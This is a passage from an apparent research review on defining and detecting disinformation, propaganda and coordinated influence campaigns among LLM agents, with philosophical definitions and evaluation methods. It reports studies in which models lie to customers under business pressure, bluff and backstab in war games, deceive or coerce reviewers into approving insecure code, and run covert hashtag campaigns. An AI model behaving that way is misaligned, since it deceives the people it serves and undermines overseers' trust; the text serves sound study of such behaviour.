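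Simion's main example is a trusted journalist who gives too much weight to any scientific disagreement and truthfully reports that some scientists doubt the safety of vaccines. The report makes viewers less willing to believe well-supported claims. The journalist has no wish to mislead and has said nothing false, but Simion considers this a classic case of disinformation. She also imagines an opaque AI system that learns to spread false claims about vaccines, although nobody designed it to and nobody benefits. In *On Conceptual Disinformation*, Simion and Kelp (2026) still hold that disinformation requires neither an intention nor a function to mislead.

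The account may cover too much. A true report that a bridge has collapsed makes it less likely that the market beyond it is busy. If the market is busy anyway, the report is disinformation about the market under this account. Simion accepts this kind of result but thinks it would be out of place to accuse anyone of disinformation, because nobody was asking about the market. That reply works in a conversation with a clear topic. But in the records of a large population, almost every message lowers the probability of some truth, so anyone judging these records has to choose which questions matter before looking for messages that mislead about them.

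El Mawas objects that Simion, like most other writers on the subject, doesn't distinguish content from the activity of spreading it. Content has no intentions, but agents spread it for reasons. He would say that the journalist is misinforming the public, since disinforming requires an intention to generate ignorance. He also thinks her list of methods is too narrow because it leaves out the use of fear or anger to make people accept poor content. Harris doesn't see why the output of Simion's AI system is disinformation rather than misinformation. Rambod, Samadi and Eslami (2026) try to combine Fallis's function with Simion's concern for effects on knowledge.

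The distinction between content and activity is the most useful of these points for reading logs. If one agent invents a plague and forty others repeat the story, there is one piece of content but forty-one acts to judge. The most practical definition of disinformation is a broader version of Fallis's. It covers content that misleads, either by creating false beliefs or by blocking true ones, and has the purpose or function of doing so. Simion's comparison of probabilities then measures how misleading the content was, but judging its purpose requires separate evidence.

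### Accounts of propaganda

*Propaganda & Persuasion* (Jowett and O'Donnell, 2015) defines propaganda as the "deliberate, systematic attempt to shape perceptions, manipulate cognitions, and direct behavior" to get a response that furthers the propagandist's intent. "Deliberate" means planned, and "systematic" means methodical. Jowett and O'Donnell put the most weight on the last condition, that the response serves the propagandist, though propaganda can help its audience too. In one example of directing behaviour, American forces dropped 29 million leaflets on Iraqi troops during the 1991 Gulf War to encourage desertion, and soldiers who took the advice may well have saved their own lives. Of the defectors, 75% said that the leaflets and radio broadcasts had influenced them, but they were talking to their captors and had reasons to say so.

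*What is Propaganda?*, a collection of definitions, includes one from 1965 by Jacques Ellul, a French writer on technology. He defined propaganda as the methods an organised group uses to make a mass of individuals take part in its actions, actively or passively, after uniting them psychologically and drawing them into an organisation. Ellul also thought that nearly all biased messages in a society were propaganda, even if the bias was unconscious. Jowett and O'Donnell find this view too sweeping to help anyone identify propaganda. But Ellul's definition draws attention to participation, which the other definitions neglect. A campaign may have succeeded once its targets turn up and vote, whatever they privately think.

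Under Sheryl Tuttle Ross's epistemic merit model (2002), a message must be defective to count as propaganda. *The Defectiveness of Propaganda*, which defends and refines her model, defines propaganda as a message that is false, inappropriate or misleadingly connected to other beliefs, and that someone uses to persuade a socially significant group on behalf of a political institution, organisation or cause. The refined version adds two conditions.

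One condition for propaganda is that the message has a direct political purpose. Schools that teach Newton's physics pass on a superseded theory, but they have no such purpose. The other condition is that the sender knew, or should have known, that the message was defective. "Should have known" covers true believers, such as a Nazi who considers his antisemitic poster accurate. A politician who carefully studies the best climate science and repeats a finding that later proves wrong is not a propagandist, because he had no way of knowing it was wrong.

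Commands can also be defective. Before the Rwandan genocide, the politician Léon Mugesera repeatedly told a Hutu audience not to let themselves be invaded. A command is neither true nor false, but this one presupposed that the Tutsi were foreign invaders. A program that checks only the factual statements in a log would miss messages like this.

Other philosophers deny that propaganda must be bad. Ross changed her mind in 2013 after protesters in Wisconsin sang satirical songs against their governor's budget bill. She thought the songs had "propaganda power" and, on the whole, no epistemic defect. Jason Stanley's influential 2015 account concerns messages presented as serving an ideal, such as freedom or equality. He considers those that erode the ideal the most dangerous. Others advance it through emotional appeals or other non-rational means, and he thinks an unjust society may need such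 rhetoric to become fairer. *The Defectiveness of Propaganda* replies that calling legitimate protest propaganda blurs a useful distinction and explains nothing new.

Stanley's account is hard to apply to agents because a judge must first know what ideals a society holds. A written constitution helps the judge identify them. If agents use the slogan "fair elections" to promote a rule that would exclude half the voters, the judge can compare the slogan with the rule's effect.

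### Why true content does not settle the matter

All four accounts allow for propaganda made of true statements. Suppose a country's news service reports a battle in which the country's army lost few soldiers and omits another in which it lost many. Every sentence is true, but viewers will assume they have heard the important news and form a false picture of the war. *The Defectiveness of Propaganda* therefore locates the defect in what the message implies.

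John Ford's film *The Battle of Midway* is harder to classify. Ford filmed the real battle and added scenes of an American family at home to strengthen support for the war. Jowett and O'Donnell call it white propaganda, meaning that its source was open and its content was neither false nor deceitful. Under Ross's original model, it would count as propaganda only if something in it was inappropriate or misleading.

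The choice between these views is partly about how to keep records. If the definition includes a defect, a judge has to decide whether a campaign misled anyone before knowing what to call it. With the neutral definition, the judge can first record an organised attempt to shape a population's beliefs or conduct for the sender's ends, and then ask separately whether it misled. The neutral definition also covers government advice on crossing the road, so calling something propaganda must not imply blame. *Telling Propaganda from Legitimate Political Persuasion* (2023) proposes making the later judgement by asking whether the method engages the audience's capacity to deliberate and whether it works against their interest in knowing the truth.

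### The definitions of those who police campaigns

In Claire Wardle and Hossein Derakhshan's 2017 report for the Council of Europe, disinformation is when "false information is knowingly shared to cause harm". This is the official definition closest to ordinary use. The report calls true information shared to cause harm "malinformation". El Mawas reports that the American and Canadian cyber security agencies have adopted this classification, but objects that it leaves "harm" undefined and that outsiders can seldom establish an intention to harm. Someone who smears one candidate may be thinking only of helping another. Similarly, a society of agents that spreads a false rumour about a competitor may only want to win a contract.

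The American military's joint manual on information operations, in its 2012 and 2014 editions, defined them as the use of several information capabilities together, alongside other military action, to influence, disrupt, corrupt or take over an adversary's decision-making while protecting one's own. The Pentagon replaced that manual in 2022 with a broader one on information in joint operations. Under the older definition, an information operation could include jamming a radio and did not have to involve a false statement. For societies of agents, it is more useful to define an information operation more narrowly, as a planned, coordinated effort by several actors to influence a target population, often with its source or coordination hidden.

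The European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service, defines foreign information manipulation and interference as a mostly legal pattern of behaviour that threatens or could damage a society's values, procedures and political processes. The behaviour must be manipulative, intentional and coordinated. The actors may be states or others, including proxies inside the target's own territory. This definition also does not require false content.

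Meta, the owner of Facebook, defines coordinated inauthentic behaviour as a coordinated effort to manipulate public debate for a strategic goal, in which fake accounts are central. Under this policy, the company can remove a network of fake accounts that posts only true statements, but not real people who openly organise to spread a falsehood. In 2019 Camille François, a researcher on online influence campaigns, combined these approaches by separating manipulative actors, deceptive behaviour and harmful content. Investigators can start from any of the three, but they will miss a covert campaign that tells the truth if they look only at content, and a lie that a government publishes under its own name if they look only at behaviour.

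### What to look for in the records

The *organiser* is whoever first set out the plan. The judge can search private messages, memory files and prompts for its earliest version. If the plan first appears in a prompt, the operator organised the campaign, and the agents carried it out.

A shared *aim* may be written down, but if it isn't, the judge has to infer it from whether the messages push their readers towards the same choice and from who would gain. Jowett and O'Donnell, in an earlier edition of their book, warn that finding the purpose of propaganda takes considerable investigation, and that propaganda needs to be studied over time because it is systematic. A log makes this easier because the judge can follow the same agents from the first draft to the last message.

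The *target* is clearest when the senders choose their readers. Membership lists show which society received each message. A post on an open forum has no obvious target unless its wording or a private plan identifies one.

Messages can be false in their content, their source or the number of speakers they appear to come from. To judge content, an observer compares the claims with the state of the world, and the events reported with those left out. The source is false when the agent that sent a message does not match the name or society it claims. The number of speakers is false when fewer agents are deciding for themselves than appear to be, as when one agent posts under thirty names. Thirty agents running on the same model, each with its own memory and goal, are not thirty fake accounts, although their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among thirty different models would be.

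*Hidden direction* means that the audience would take the speakers to be acting on their own, but a private instruction shows that they weren't. Private planning alone doesn't count, because every society does it. The supposed passing trader with a script meets the definition, but an ambassador with secret orders doesn't, since everyone knows ambassadors have orders.

| Term | Who is behind it | Aim | Target | Must content mislead? | Must source or numbers be false? | Must direction be hidden? |
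|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation, by function | Anyone, even one agent | To mislead, or none if misleading pays | Anyone | Yes, but it may be true | No | No |
| Disinformation, by ignorance | Anyone | None required | Anyone | It must tend to increase ignorance | No | No |
| Propaganda, neutral sense | An organised sender | A response that serves the sender | Any population, including the sender's own | No | No | No |
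| Propaganda, defective-message sense | An institution, organisation or cause, or someone acting for it | Persuasion for political ends | A socially significant group | Yes, if only by what it implies or presupposes | No | No |
| Information operation | Several actors with a plan | To influence the target | Another population or its leaders | No | No, but common | No, but common |
| Foreign information manipulation and interference | Coordinated actors or their proxies | Manipulation that could damage the target's values or political processes | Another society | No | No, but common | No, but common |
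| Coordinated inauthentic behaviour | A network of accounts | A strategic goal | A public debate, at home or abroad | No | Yes, fake accounts are central | Usually |

### Hard cases

Suppose a society broadcasts, under its own name, every theft by a rival's traders and never mentions their honest deals. The reports are accurate, but if only 5 of 200 trades were thefts, a listener who takes the reports as typical will badly overestimate the risk. This is propaganda in the neutral sense. It is also disinformation by function if the society selects the cases to create that impression. It isn't coordinated inauthentic behaviour, because nobody is pretending to be anyone else. The judge would need to know whether the audience expected a full record, because a bulletin called "Thefts this week" is much less misleading than one called "Trade news".

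The definitions differ on how to classify a creed that agents spread sincerely. The priests' preaching in *Project Sid* was organised communication meant to shape a population, so it was propaganda in the neutral sense. The experimenters who wrote the prompts were its authors. If the agents had invented the creed themselves and believed it, the verdict under the defective-message model would depend on whether they should have known better. A fair way to judge that is by what they could have found in their memory and with their tools. Fallis would ask whether the priests gained something from conversions, such as gifts or votes, that kept a misleading doctrine in circulation.

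Agents can also align without a plan, as they did on branch names in Anthropic's experiment, and the same could happen with a hostile story. If forty agents independently read about a failed delivery and conclude that the neighbours are cheats, their posts will look like a campaign even though no information operation has taken place. But if the forum then promotes the angriest posts and their writers gain influence, a false version of the story could acquire the function of misleading without anyone organising it. Ellul might call the result propaganda, but Jowett and O'Donnell would not, because they require deliberate planning.

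When agents repeat a false rumour in good faith, whether it counts as disinformation depends on its source. Fallis discusses a press secretary who innocently passes on her boss's falsehood, which remains disinformation because the boss meant it to mislead. The judge traces the rumour back through the records, one repetition at a time. If it started with an agent that misread a note, it began as an error. If a rival planted it, the agents that repeated it are unwitting carriers, and counting them as members of the operation would exaggerate its size.

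The last case is propaganda aimed at a society's own members. It meets the neutral definition, and if leaders use invented citizens to praise their decisions, it is also coordinated inauthentic behaviour. It is not foreign interference. American military doctrine has traditionally made a similar distinction, rejecting communications designed to change the behaviour of the American public, but other doctrine lists changing behaviour at home among its aims. Domestic messages still matter when judging rivalry between societies, because they may harm neighbours who never receive them. Abdurahman and colleagues made two groups more hostile by planting statements about threats, and a society's own leaders are well placed to plant such statements.

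### Whether a population of software can be propagandised

One view is that a message to an AI agent can't be propaganda, because propaganda works on attitudes, loyalties and fears, and a language model may only be playing a character that has them. On this view, a hostile message is closer to an unauthorised command than to a speech, and the supposed conversion disappears if the operator deletes the agent's memory file. A population of copies may not be a public either. If the same sentence sways every copy of one model, the sender has exploited one weakness many times, which looks more like breaking into a computer system than persuading a crowd.

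The opposite answer starts from the definitions. Jowett and O'Donnell's definition of propaganda ends with a response that serves the sender, and agents' responses are recorded. Harris argues that even among people, disinformation may change what they do without changing what they believe. The philosopher Megan Hyska, who rejects definitions of propaganda based on belief, proposes that it must create or destroy group agency, roughly the ability of a group to act as one. A society of agents can gain or lose that ability whatever its members' internal states. The tax vote in *Project Sid* is a small example, since the influencers changed what the village decided as a group without anyone editing the villagers' software.

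Both answers fit some real cases, and the records can help show which fits a particular one. El Mawas points out that drugging someone may leave them misinformed but isn't an information hazard, because it doesn't work through content. An experimenter can test for this difference by rewording the message. If a warning about dishonest neighbours changes votes in any paraphrase, and changes them less when the agents see evidence against it, the agents are responding to its content. If the effect needs one exact string of characters and persists whatever evidence the agents see, the sender has tampered with the agents, and "propaganda" is the wrong word. Many cases will fall in between, since people also respond to slogans that lose their force when rephrased.

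## Checking statements against facts, plans and later actions

Suppose a society of agents sends its neighbours this message: "Our store is empty, and we won't attack anyone tomorrow. Please keep your traders at home." A judge needs to know whether the message is false and whether the sender knew that before asking whether it belongs to a campaign. In a simulated population, the judge can look up the state of the store and the sender's prompt, notes and next move. The judge can use these records to answer different questions, and a score based on only one of them can be badly wrong.

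### Finding a claim to check

The message contains a claim about the present, a claim about the sender's plans and a request, and each needs its own score. "Our store is empty" is false if the store held grain when the message was sent, even if raiders emptied it an hour later. "We won't attack anyone tomorrow" states an intention, so an attack the next day is evidence that the sender lied, but not proof. The request is neither true nor false, but it implies that the traders have a reason to stay at home, and the judge can check whether they do.

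Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, ran 1,100 text-only games of *Among Us*, in which hidden impostors kill crewmates and then try to deflect suspicion at meetings. About 98% of what agents said at these meetings was meant to get others to do something, such as "Let's all check Electrical next." Only 1.7% of the impostors' utterances asserted a fact. A program that extracts only factual assertions would therefore skip nearly everything the impostors said, including any proposal to search the wrong room.

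Tying each score to exact words also helps. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) presents KnownLieBench, a test of customer-service agents in which a language model grades the dialogues. The software counts a lie only if the grader supplies a quotation that matches something the agent wrote. This check excludes verdicts based on invented quotations, but the grader can still misjudge a real one.

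### What the sender knew

Comparing a claim with the facts shows whether the claim is false, but not whether the agent making it knew that. In the resource-and-war game in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, 20 agents compete with industry and arms while drawing on a shared biosphere. The designers told the agents that green industry would replenish the biosphere, but it could only slow the losses. An agent that assured its neighbours it was restoring the biosphere would have been repeating false information from the designers.

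The judge therefore needs the prompt as it stood when the agent spoke. If the prompt didn't contain the truth and the agent couldn't have known it from training, the agent probably wasn't lying about that fact. If the prompt did contain it, the agent may have lied or may have overlooked it, and asking the agent a neutral question about the fact can help to show which.

KnownLieBench checks that an agent knows the correct answer before scoring it for deception. In a typical case, a shop owes a customer a refund to the original card but would rather keep the money. The model first reads the policy and the customer's record, with no customer present and no business pressure, and answers whether the customer is entitled to the refund. Only cases that it answers correctly count. The model then deals with a simulated customer under one of three prompts: an honest control, a business objective that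 favours refusing, or an explicit instruction to deny the entitlement and invent an explanation. The 112 cases cover eight kinds of service. In 48 of them refusal is correct, which tests whether the grader mistakes justified refusals for lies.

Ignorance explained few of the false claims. The models for which the paper reports this check identified what the company owed in 89% to 100% of such cases, and made false claims in at most 2.1% of the honest controls. On average, the 18 models lied in about 24% of scored dialogues under the business objective alone and about 69% when instructed to lie, but the models differed widely. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 hardly ever lied under either prompt, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in more than half of the dialogues without any instruction to do so. With distrustful customers, Gemini 2.5 Flash lied in 9% of dialogues under the business objective and 88%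 under instruction. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in 86% of instructed dialogues with the same customers, so a test of instructed lies alone would have rated the two models about the same.

The knowledge check covers only the entitlement. An agent can know that a refund is due and still invent a deadline for claiming it, which the check doesn't cover. In the records of 15 models, about a third of the lies told under the business objective came from dialogues in which the agent disclosed at some point what the company owed. Leaving those dialogues out lowers the lie rate from 21.9% to 14.7%. The check also comes before the conversation, and an agent may lose track of a fact after several turns.

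In a simulated population, the judge can do better by questioning a copy of the agent made at the moment it sent the message, so that the question doesn't disturb the original run. Asking the question several times also helps.

### Announced plans and later attacks

In the resource-and-war game, all the agents ran on GPT-5 mini and could announce each turn whether they would attack next turn, and whom. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* compares about 18,700 of these announcements with what the agents then did. The table lists the paper's five categories, and the last column gives reasons why an honest agent might be misclassified.

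| Category | Announced | Did next turn | Counted as a lie? | Possible innocent reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest peace | No attack | No attack | No | |
| Honest threat | Attack on X | Attacked X | No | |
| Bluff | Attack on X | Attacked nobody | Yes | X had built up its forces |
| Diversion | Attack on X | Attacked Y | Yes | Y had become an easier target |
| Backstab | No attack | Attacked X | Yes | X had attacked first |

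By this count, 44% of announcements were dishonest when agents had no permission to lie, and 65% were when the prompt told them they were allowed to. Most of the increase came from diversion, which doubled from 17% to 34% of announcements. Bluffing rose less, and backstabbing stayed between about 0.4% and 2%.

The paper's method can't establish its conclusion that deception emerges without permission, because it counts every announcement that an agent didn't carry out as a lie. An attack succeeded only if the attacker had more military blocks than its target, and agents saw their neighbours' current holdings at the start of each turn. With more than 300 attacks per run, the best target must often have changed between announcement and action. Forgetfulness is a less likely explanation for the mismatches, since the prompt reminded each agent of its previous announcement. The 44% is best read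 as the share of announcements that agents didn't carry out. It could also leave out some lies, since an agent might announce an attack it didn't intend, then change its mind and attack.

The false account of the biosphere could not by itself make an announcement about an attack false, but it could have led agents to make plans they later had to revise. In a separate test, the researchers told some agents how much of the biosphere was left. The share of broken announcements stayed at 65% to 70%, but diversions became less common and bluffs more common. Agents' beliefs about their environment therefore affected how their announcements failed.

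The rise from 44% to 65% is better evidence of lying, because permission was the only intended difference between the two conditions. Changing circumstances probably don't explain a 21-point increase, although agents with permission also attacked slightly more often. The low figure for backstabbing is a share of all announcements, so it would be small even if agents broke most of their promises of peace, provided they made few of them. The share of peace promises that agents broke would be more informative.

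Recording each agent's private plan when it makes an announcement would distinguish lies from changes of mind. An agent that announced an attack on X while planning to attack Y lied. If its plan matched the announcement but it later did something else, it changed its mind. A run in which agents write plans that nobody else reads would also show how often they change their minds when they have no one to deceive. If they abandoned 35% of those private plans, for example, their failure to follow through on 44% of public announcements would be weak evidence of lying.

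### Classifying the message

The comparisons can now be put together. The table gives the most that each combination usually supports.

| The claim | What the sender had seen | Notes, plan or next action | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | The same false report, from another source | Acts on the report | Honest error; check the source |
| False | Nothing either way | Any | Unsupported claim |
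| False | The truth, but a copy answers the neutral question wrongly | Acts as if the claim were true | Misreading or lapse of memory |
| False | The truth, and a copy answers correctly | Acts on the truth | Probable lie |
| True | A further fact that would change the listener's choice | Notes or repeated conduct suggest the sender wanted the listener to miss it | Misleading truth or omission |
| Plan not carried out | New information after the announcement | Private plan matched the announcement | Changed plan |
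| Plan not carried out | Any | Private plan contradicted the announcement | Lie about intentions |

Many messages will fit none of these rows. The judge should leave them unresolved, because a forced choice between "honest" and "deceptive" would produce labels that the evidence doesn't support. A probable lie needs another check before it counts as deception, such as removing the reward for lying and rerunning to see whether the false claim disappears.

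If the sender made an honest error, the judge repeats the comparison for whichever agent supplied the claim.

### What false claims do to their listeners

Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, measured how far one agent could influence another through persuasion, deception and coercion. They define persuasion as supplying information, arguments or framings that the target takes into its own reasoning. Deception gives the target false information to reason from. Coercion changes the target's incentives by threatening and imposing penalties.

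In three of the five environments, one agent asks another to approve something it should reject, such as a proposal that breaches data-protection rules, code with a known type of security flaw, or a research report that departs from its registered plan. In the fourth, two agents negotiate a meeting time for their users. The fifth, which tests only persuasion, is a shared research project where one agent tries to steer the other's work in an unproductive direction.

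The table shows how much each method raised approval across the three review environments, in percentage points.

| Method | Among compliant attempts | By assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 35.5 | 31.2 |
| Persuasion | 17.7 | 18.9 |
| Coercion | 15.0 | 5.7 |

The first column includes only the runs where the sender used the assigned method and followed its other instructions. The second includes every run where the sender received the instruction, even if it refused. For coercion, the columns differ mainly because Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused in 95% of its runs. For persuasion, the second column includes many runs where the sender broke a rule against making things up.

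Both estimates have a weakness. Assignment gives a fair comparison, but mixes ability with willingness. Selecting compliant attempts removes the refusals but makes the groups less comparable, because agents may be more willing to threaten in some cases than in others. Smith and colleagues therefore also estimate the effect among runs in which the sender makes an attempt only because of the instruction. In its simplest form, the calculation is

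effect of attempting = effect of assignment / increase in the share of runs with an attempt

If an instruction to threaten raised approval by 6 points and the share of senders that made threats by 60 percentage points, the effect of making a threat would be 6 / 0.6 = 10 points. This assumes that the instruction affects approval only through the threat attempt, which was only partly true here. Allowing for that, the effect is about 36 points for deception and about 6 for coercion, so the table's 15.0 for coercion is probably too high.

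All the estimates also include an effect of persistence, because a baseline run ended at the reviewer's first decision, while a sender told to exert influence could continue after a rejection. Some reviewers may have given in to a fourth message regardless of its content.

These figures show what agents can do when told to influence others, but give little evidence of how often they would choose to deceive. The persuasion runs give better evidence of this because their prompt forbade fabrication. Even so, 57% of the transcripts from the review environments contained a false claim, compared with 3.5% at baseline. In 18% of the transcripts, the sender made a false claim and later acknowledged having said something untrue. An instruction to win an argument seems to have been enough to make some agents lie, even though they were told not to.

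Of the five environments, the scheduling negotiation is most like a dispute between rival societies, because each agent serves a different user. Lying was more effective than threatening and led to fewer failed negotiations. Deceivers got their preferred time in 69.7% of runs, and 13.4% of runs ended without a meeting. Agents told to use coercion got their preferred time in 53.5% of runs, and 44.7% ended without a meeting, though that last figure may be too high because these negotiations had fewer turns. However, each listener faced a single sender and had no fellow members to consult.

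### Misleading without a false claim

Smith and colleagues count a claim as false only if the documents in the scenario contradict it. They do not count strategic omissions, hidden intentions or statements that are technically true but misleading. This makes the scoring more reliable, but a sender can avoid being flagged by choosing its words carefully or by making claims that nobody can check.

In the code reviews, some senders made claims about things they had no way of knowing, such as which traffic a network device would let through. When senders were instructed to deceive, reviewers approved 48% of runs with a detected false claim and 44% of runs without one. Most of the approvals without a detected false claim rested partly on claims the sender couldn't have known to be true, which the reviewers repeated as fact. A judge who counted only contradicted statements would have flagged none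 of these claims.

Milkowski and Weninger use broader categories in their *Among Us* study. Falsification is stating something known to be false, concealment is withholding relevant facts, and equivocation is using vague language that is technically true but misleading. Gemini, a language model, classified 91.2% of the deceptive utterances as equivocation, 2.2% as falsification and 0.7% as concealment, with the rest missing or unclassifiable.

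The innocent crewmates' utterances also fell mostly under equivocation, so this is weaker evidence than it seems that agents prefer vagueness to lies. The category may reflect how these agents usually talk. All of them ran on Llama 3.2, an old model by 2026, and newer models may speak more plainly. Equivocation was more frequent in games with more ejections (a correlation of 0.57), which Milkowski and Weninger see as a response to suspicion, but a longer game also allows more ejections and more talk of every kind. None of the three forms of deception predicted who won.

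A more direct test for omission is whether the missing fact would have changed the listener's decision. The judge lists the relevant facts in the sender's prompt, adds one that the message left out, and reruns the listener. If a neighbour that agreed to a trade now refuses, the missing fact mattered. To investigate whether the sender left it out on purpose, the judge can check whether the sender gives the same fact to allies.

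### Creating opportunities to deceive

Deception may rarely be useful in an ordinary run. *Fig* (Gu, Wang and Ouporov, 2026) presents a system that creates situations where it is. A user describes a behaviour in plain English, and the system picks suitable games from a catalogue of 135 or invents new ones. It then changes the rules, the opponents or the information given to the player so that the behaviour becomes useful. For example, it might add an opponent that trusts verbal promises. The player's only instruction is to play to win.

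*Fig* defines deception as sustaining a false belief or misleading story over several turns and adapting to keep it going. It separately scores whether the player attempted this, carried it out and succeeded. Across five models, players attempted deception in 54.8% of the episodes with a usable score, but the share fell considerably at each later stage. The 54.8% rate can't be compared directly with the lie rates in the other studies, since a single false statement would count as a lie in KnownLieBench but wouldn't meet *Fig*'s definition of deception.

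The figure also doesn't show that the changes to the games caused the deception. For 12 deception scenarios, Gu and colleagues could run a matched version without the changes. Attempts were 5.9 percentage points more common in the altered games, with a 95% interval from −4.5 to 17.6, so the true effect could be zero. The difference may be small because many of the original games already rewarded deception. A single change can still have a large effect. In a game about contributing to a common fund, attempts at deceptive signalling rose from 2 in 12 episodes to 8 in 12 when the system made the other players raise their contributions after the tested player had contributed generously twice.

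Human reviewers said the target behaviour was hard to distinguish from normal play in some scenarios. They also found players that had misunderstood the rules. In one game, a player mistook the number of agents in a berth for a score and concluded that an ally had betrayed it. If it had accused the ally in public, it would have been making a false statement that it believed.

The most useful idea in *Fig* for studying two rival societies is the matched control. A judge could give both societies a chance to profit from deception, such as a one-off trade that neither can verify, and compare their messages with those they send when the same trade can be verified.

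### Errors made by model graders

No one can read every message in a large population, so most of these studies use a model grader, a language model that classifies what other agents wrote. Researchers check graders against people, often with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the study by Smith and colleagues, human annotators and the grader gave the same answer to 75% of yes-or-no questions about what the sender did. The annotators answered "yes" 33% of the time and the grader 36%, so random answers at those rates would agree (0.33 × 0.36) + (0.67 × 0.64) ≈ 0.548 of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.75 − 0.548) / (1 − 0.548) ≈ 0.45, which is only moderate. Part of the problem is that people also find these judgements hard, since two annotators agreed with each other in only 68% of cases. When they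 did agree, their answer matched the grader's 91% of the time across all the questions they were asked.

| Study | What people and the grader both judged | Grader agrees with people | People agree with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | Questions about the sender's conduct, 300 transcripts | 75% | 68% |
| Milkowski and Weninger | Type of deception, 50 utterances | 86% | 73% |
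| Gu and colleagues, catalogue games | Whether the player attempted the behaviour, 57 cases | 86% | 85% |
| KnownLieBench | Whether the agent lied, 60 dialogues | 93% | Not comparable: two annotators settled on one answer |

A grader can be accurate overall but unreliable in one category. Annotators confirmed only 43% of the cases that Smith and colleagues' grader labeled as a sender refusing its instructions. In some of the errors, the sender had only refused a request from the reviewer, such as one to revise the proposal. The choice of grader also affects the measured lie rate. When KnownLieBench replaced GPT-5.1 with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the grader on part of its data, the rate changed by 6.8 points on average and by as much as 16. Every grader tested still found more lying under instruction than under the business objective, so comparisons between conditions are more trustworthy than the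 rates themselves.

*Fig* combines its grader with mechanical checks of the game's records, such as rewards received. The system counts the behaviour if either a mechanical check or the grader finds it. The checks therefore recover cases that the grader misses, but they cannot correct its false positives.

Such false alarms are a serious problem when lies are rare. Suppose a log contains 10,000 messages, of which 100 are lies, and a grader catches 90% of the lies but also flags 5% of the honest messages. It will flag 90 lies and 495 honest messages, so only about 15% of the flagged messages will be lies. A grader that did well on a test set full of lies can therefore do badly on the messages from an ordinary week of trade between two societies. The judge should have people label a random sample from the actual log, including messages the grader passed, and should report how many honest messages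 in the sample were flagged and how many lies were missed.

### Stated reasons and internal activity

An agent's written reasoning is useful evidence when it contains an explicit plan to mislead, especially if the agent then follows the plan. But an agent's stated reasons may leave out what caused its action. Smith and colleagues examined the messages in which reviewers approved a request after a threat. Reviewers mentioned the threats or their costs in 71 sentences, but never as a reason for approving. The sender's arguments may have convinced the reviewers, or the reviewers may have given in to the threat and used the arguments as a respectable justification. Rerunning the exchange with the same arguments but no threat could settle this, whereas reading the messages more closely won't.

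Asking the agent afterwards has similar limits. When asked whether they had said anything they believed was false, senders acknowledged between 18% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 100% (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) of their false claims. The denials could be further lies or honest mistakes. The 35.5-point estimate for deception includes only runs with an acknowledged falsehood, so it gives more weight to models that admit their false claims.

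Detectors that read a model's internal activity are meant to avoid relying on its words. The usual method is to record the numbers inside the model as it processes true and false statements, and to look for a pattern that separates the two. According to KnownLieBench's review of earlier work, models can carry information about what is true even when their output contradicts it, which makes a lie detector possible in principle.

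KnownLieBench tested one such method, the Jacobian lens, which translates a model's internal state into the words it is likely to produce. The test used Qwen3.5-27B and Llama-3.1-8B in 16 short scenarios about whether a customer was entitled to something. The score was the strength of "yes" minus the strength of "no". In both models, the score at the moment of answering was lower when the prompt told the model to deny the entitlement.

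On its own, this is weak evidence of a detectable lie. A model about to write "no" should lean towards "no" whether it is lying, playing a part or wrong. A reading taken from Qwen earlier, when the customer asked the question, is more promising. Qwen's internal state already differed depending on whether the customer was entitled, and it looked much the same under honest and deceptive instructions. A detector could look for an internal "yes" at that point followed by a written "no". Llama didn't show the same strong early pattern, so this approach might have worked on only one of the two models. The researchers warn against treating the readings as direct measures of belief or intention.

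The pilot also used direct instructions to deceive in single exchanges, whereas an agent in a society might lie over many rounds because its group gains from it. A detector for that setting would need testing on lies told without instruction, honest denials and honest mistakes. It would also need access to the internals of both societies' models, which a judge may not have if one society runs on a company's closed system.

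## How groups of agents run a campaign against another population

A campaign usually begins before the target population receives any message. Someone settles on an aim, works out which members must change their minds or actions, and finds or invents speakers they will listen to. Agents that do this work can leave traces of it in their notes and private messages. In the experiments closest to such a campaign, researchers did some of this work themselves and always supplied the aim, so each experiment is evidence about only part of a campaign.

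### The stages

Analysts of human campaigns often use DISARM, an open catalogue of disinformation tactics and techniques. Its format comes from a catalogue that computer security teams use to describe hacking, and it sorts tactics into four phases: plan, prepare, execute and assess. The table divides these phases into six stages and shows what a judge could look for among agents.

| Stage | DISARM phase | Possible evidence in the records | Innocent equivalent |
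|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing an aim | Plan | The earliest prompt, note or private message that names a change wanted in the other society | Wanting better terms from a neighbour |
| Studying the audience | Plan | Questions about who votes, who trades with whom and who distrusts whom | Market research |
| Establishing sources | Prepare | New accounts, or a run of accurate messages before the first misleading one | A newcomer earning a good name |
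| Seeding a message | Execute | The claim's first appearance outside the group | An announcement |
| Amplifying it | Execute | Members repeat, endorse or re-share the claim | Real agreement |
| Adapting to feedback | Assess | New wording or new targets after a review of what worked | Any seller improving its pitch |

Every stage of a campaign has an innocent equivalent, so a single stage is not enough to identify one. Better evidence comes from links between stages, such as a private note that states the aim and names the speakers who later repeat the claim. Some stages may also leave no separate trace, because an agent can study the audience and write the message in a single call to the model, whereas a human operation might use a different team for each.

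### Ten campaign agents and forty ordinary ones

The most detailed experiment on amplification and adaptation is by Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*. They simulated a social network modelled on X, with 50 agents all running on Llama 3.3 70B, an old model by late 2026. Ten agents ran a campaign. The other 40 were ordinary users with profiles drawn from real Twitter accounts. Half of these users were sympathetic to the campaign's politics and half were opposed. In each of 50 steps, agents saw up to 100 recommended posts and could post, comment, re-share, follow others or stay silent.

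Orlando and colleagues prompted the campaign agents to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag that nobody else knew at the start. They varied what these agents knew about one another. In the "common goal" condition, each agent knew the aim but not who shared it. In "teammate awareness", each agent also had a list of the other nine. In "collective decision-making", the agents had the list and met privately every five steps. At these meetings they read figures on how their posts had performed, and each made three recommendations. A separate coordinating agent then ranked the recommendations and sent back the five most popular.

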